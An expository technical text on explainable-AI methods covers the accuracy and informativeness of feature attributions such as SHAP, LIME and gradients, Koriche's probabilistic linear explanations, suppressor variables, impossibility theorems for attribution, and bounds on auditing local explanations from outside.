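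*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023) uses synthetic models that are sums of known terms, some of which involve several features. Every method's attributions became less accurate as the number of features and the number and order of interactions grew, though SHAP's remained the most accurate. LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the models at all, and the larger models it did explain were the simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve with more features. An average over successful runs would have hidden these failures.

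A user can test the procedure by running it with the same sampler, baseline and settings on a linear model that has the same features and weights the user has chosen. If the procedure can't recover those weights, it is unlikely to work on the real model. Success is weaker evidence, because the real model may be nonlinear.

### Probabilistic linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues offer a guarantee about predictions rather than coefficients. Their surrogates have at most k non-zero weights w and match the model f exactly at the explained point x, so w·x = f(x), with every feature coded as +1 or −1. In one of their examples, a loan has an interest rate of 8%, to which a low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11.

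The guarantee concerns the relevance error, the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over inputs z with the same surrogate score as x. Minimising this error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard, so it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. The method therefore minimises the fidelity error, the average of (f(z) − w·z)²/4 over all sampled inputs, and uses it to bound the relevance error.

The bound has a short proof. Their sampling distribution flips each feature independently, with odds of e^(−σ) to 1. An input therefore agrees with x on all k features in the explanation with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and every such input has the same score as x. So the probability of having the same score, P, is at least this large. For inputs with the same score, w·z = w·x = f(x), so the two squared errors are equal. Hence

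relevance error ≤ fidelity error / P ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The proof holds for any weights that satisfy w·x = f(x), even if they aren't the best ones. A user can therefore estimate the fidelity error on fresh samples and multiply it by the factor in the bound. The bound does not cover LIME's surrogates, because they generally don't match the model at the explained point.

A surrogate can have a low relevance error even when its weights differ from the model's. For example, let f(z) = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ and x = (1, 1), and let the surrogate use only one feature. The surrogate must predict 0.8 at x, so it gives the first feature a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With σ = 3, the fidelity error is 0.0081 and the relevance error is at most 0.0085.

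In the experiments, an exact search proved its solutions optimal within seconds on small and medium problems but could not do so on the largest. A faster approximate search usually had a relevance error within a few hundredths of the exact search's.

### What a correct coefficient licenses

Even a perfectly recovered coefficient describes only the model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a sensor that records a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and another that records only the interference, x₂ = d. The best model recovers the signal as x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight cancels the interference, but the sensor is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. If the signal indicated a disease, a doctor would be wrong to read the −1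 as evidence that the second sensor detects it.

PatternLocal replaces the surrogate's weights with the covariance between each feature and the surrogate's output, computed on training data near the explained point. If s and d have variance 1, the covariances over the whole data set are 1 and 0, so the suppressor gets no attribution. However, the published derivation uses these whole-data covariances even for a local neighbourhood. With normally distributed data and a Gaussian distance weight of width 1, the local covariances are 0.4 and −0.2, and as the width shrinks, their ratio returns to that of the original weights. The method therefore removes suppressors only if the neighbourhood is wide enough for the data in it to keep roughly the same correlations as the whole data set.

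A correct gradient also does not necessarily predict how the model's output changes when the input changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* formalizes this by comparing the set of functions that agree with the model's prediction at x0 with the subset that also share its explanation there. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, a random sample of inputs has some combination of predictions that a function in the full set can produce but no function in the subset can.

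By this standard, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for functions whose gradients have bounded length. For example, adding −0.001 × sin(1400(x − x0)) to 0.7x changes no prediction by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope at x0 from 0.7 to −0.7. Any finite number of gradients is also uninformative, because a function can oscillate near each explained point without restricting its behavior elsewhere.

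A gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius r and a stability constant δ, meaning that within r of x0 the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between two inputs. Then

|f(x0 + u) − f(x0) − ∇f(x0)·u| ≤ δ‖u‖²/2 whenever ‖u‖ ≤ r.

Suppose the gradient for income is 0.7, with δ = 0.1 and r = 2. Raising income by two units must then raise the log-odds by between 1.2 and 1.6, which an applicant could act on. But a user who sees only predictions can refute a claimed value of δ, not confirm it, because the gradient might change sharply between the queried inputs, so the developer has to supply δ.

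### Attributions that add up

Many users prefer attributions that add up to the prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call a method complete if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline. They call a method linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

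Their main theorem concerns a user who must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours the model has near x, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. If the model class is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, the worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing how the prediction responds to small changes in a feature. For example, two single-feature models can both predict 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the explained point x = 2. Model A stays at 0 until x = 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. Model B rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls by 1 per unit. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both, although their gradients at x = 2 are 1 and −1. A LIME surrogate fitted to masks would also return 1 for both,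 because masking evaluates each model only at x = 0 and x = 2. A surrogate fitted to small perturbations around x = 2 would return the gradients.

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, for small enough δ (here a distance), gradients can always tell whether changing a feature by up to δ moves the output by at most δε/2 or by more than δε. This is false as stated, with one δ for all models differentiable at x. Let u be the change in the feature. The functions 0 and 2εu²/δ both have zero gradient at u = 0, but the second changes by 2δε when u = δ.

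The claim holds if curvature is bounded. If the slope changes at a rate of at most β, a model of the less sensitive kind has an absolute slope of at most ε/2 + βδ/2, and one of the more sensitive kind has an absolute slope above ε − βδ/2. These ranges do not overlap if δ ≤ ε/(2β), so a threshold on the gradient separates the models without error. This is consistent with the result that gradients are uninformative for arbitrary differentiable functions, because that result does not bound curvature. The same bound does not help attributions that add up if β is moderately large, since models A and B still share an attribution after their corners are rounded off.

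Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, then tested whether feature attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME with Gaussian perturbations sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

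One recommended check is to query the model directly about the behaviour of interest. For a model with ten features and a Lipschitz constant of 1, about 20,000 queries can detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing the features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Auditing explanations from outside

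An outside auditor may not be able to choose queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes an auditor who receives random data points, each with the model's decision and the provider's explanation. Each explanation consists of a simple classifier and the region where it is supposed to hold. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model on more than a chosen fraction of their region.

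Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove upper and lower bounds on the number of points an audit requires, which depends mainly on the share of the data that falls in the smallest region. An auditor cannot check an explanation whose region contains no other data point. Suppose the data spread evenly over a cube and each region covers half the range of every feature. With ten features, a region contains one data point in 1,024, so the auditor needs roughly a thousand points to expect one other point in a given explanation's region. With 50 features, the auditor needs about 10¹⁵. They conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations cannot audit a typical high-dimensional model, and that a regulator would need more access to the model.

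An auditor who can choose the queries can draw inputs from one region and submit them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 queries are enough to estimate the rate of disagreement there to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. This tests only the fit. A provider could also shrink each region until almost any classifier fits it, so the auditor should require a stated minimum region size.

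Explanations can also reduce the number of queries needed to audit the model. *XAudit* (2022) finds that the theoretical reduction varies greatly between explanation methods, though every type of explanation in its experiments significantly reduced the average number of queries. Its analysis assumes that the explanations are correct and leaves approximate or incorrect ones to future work.
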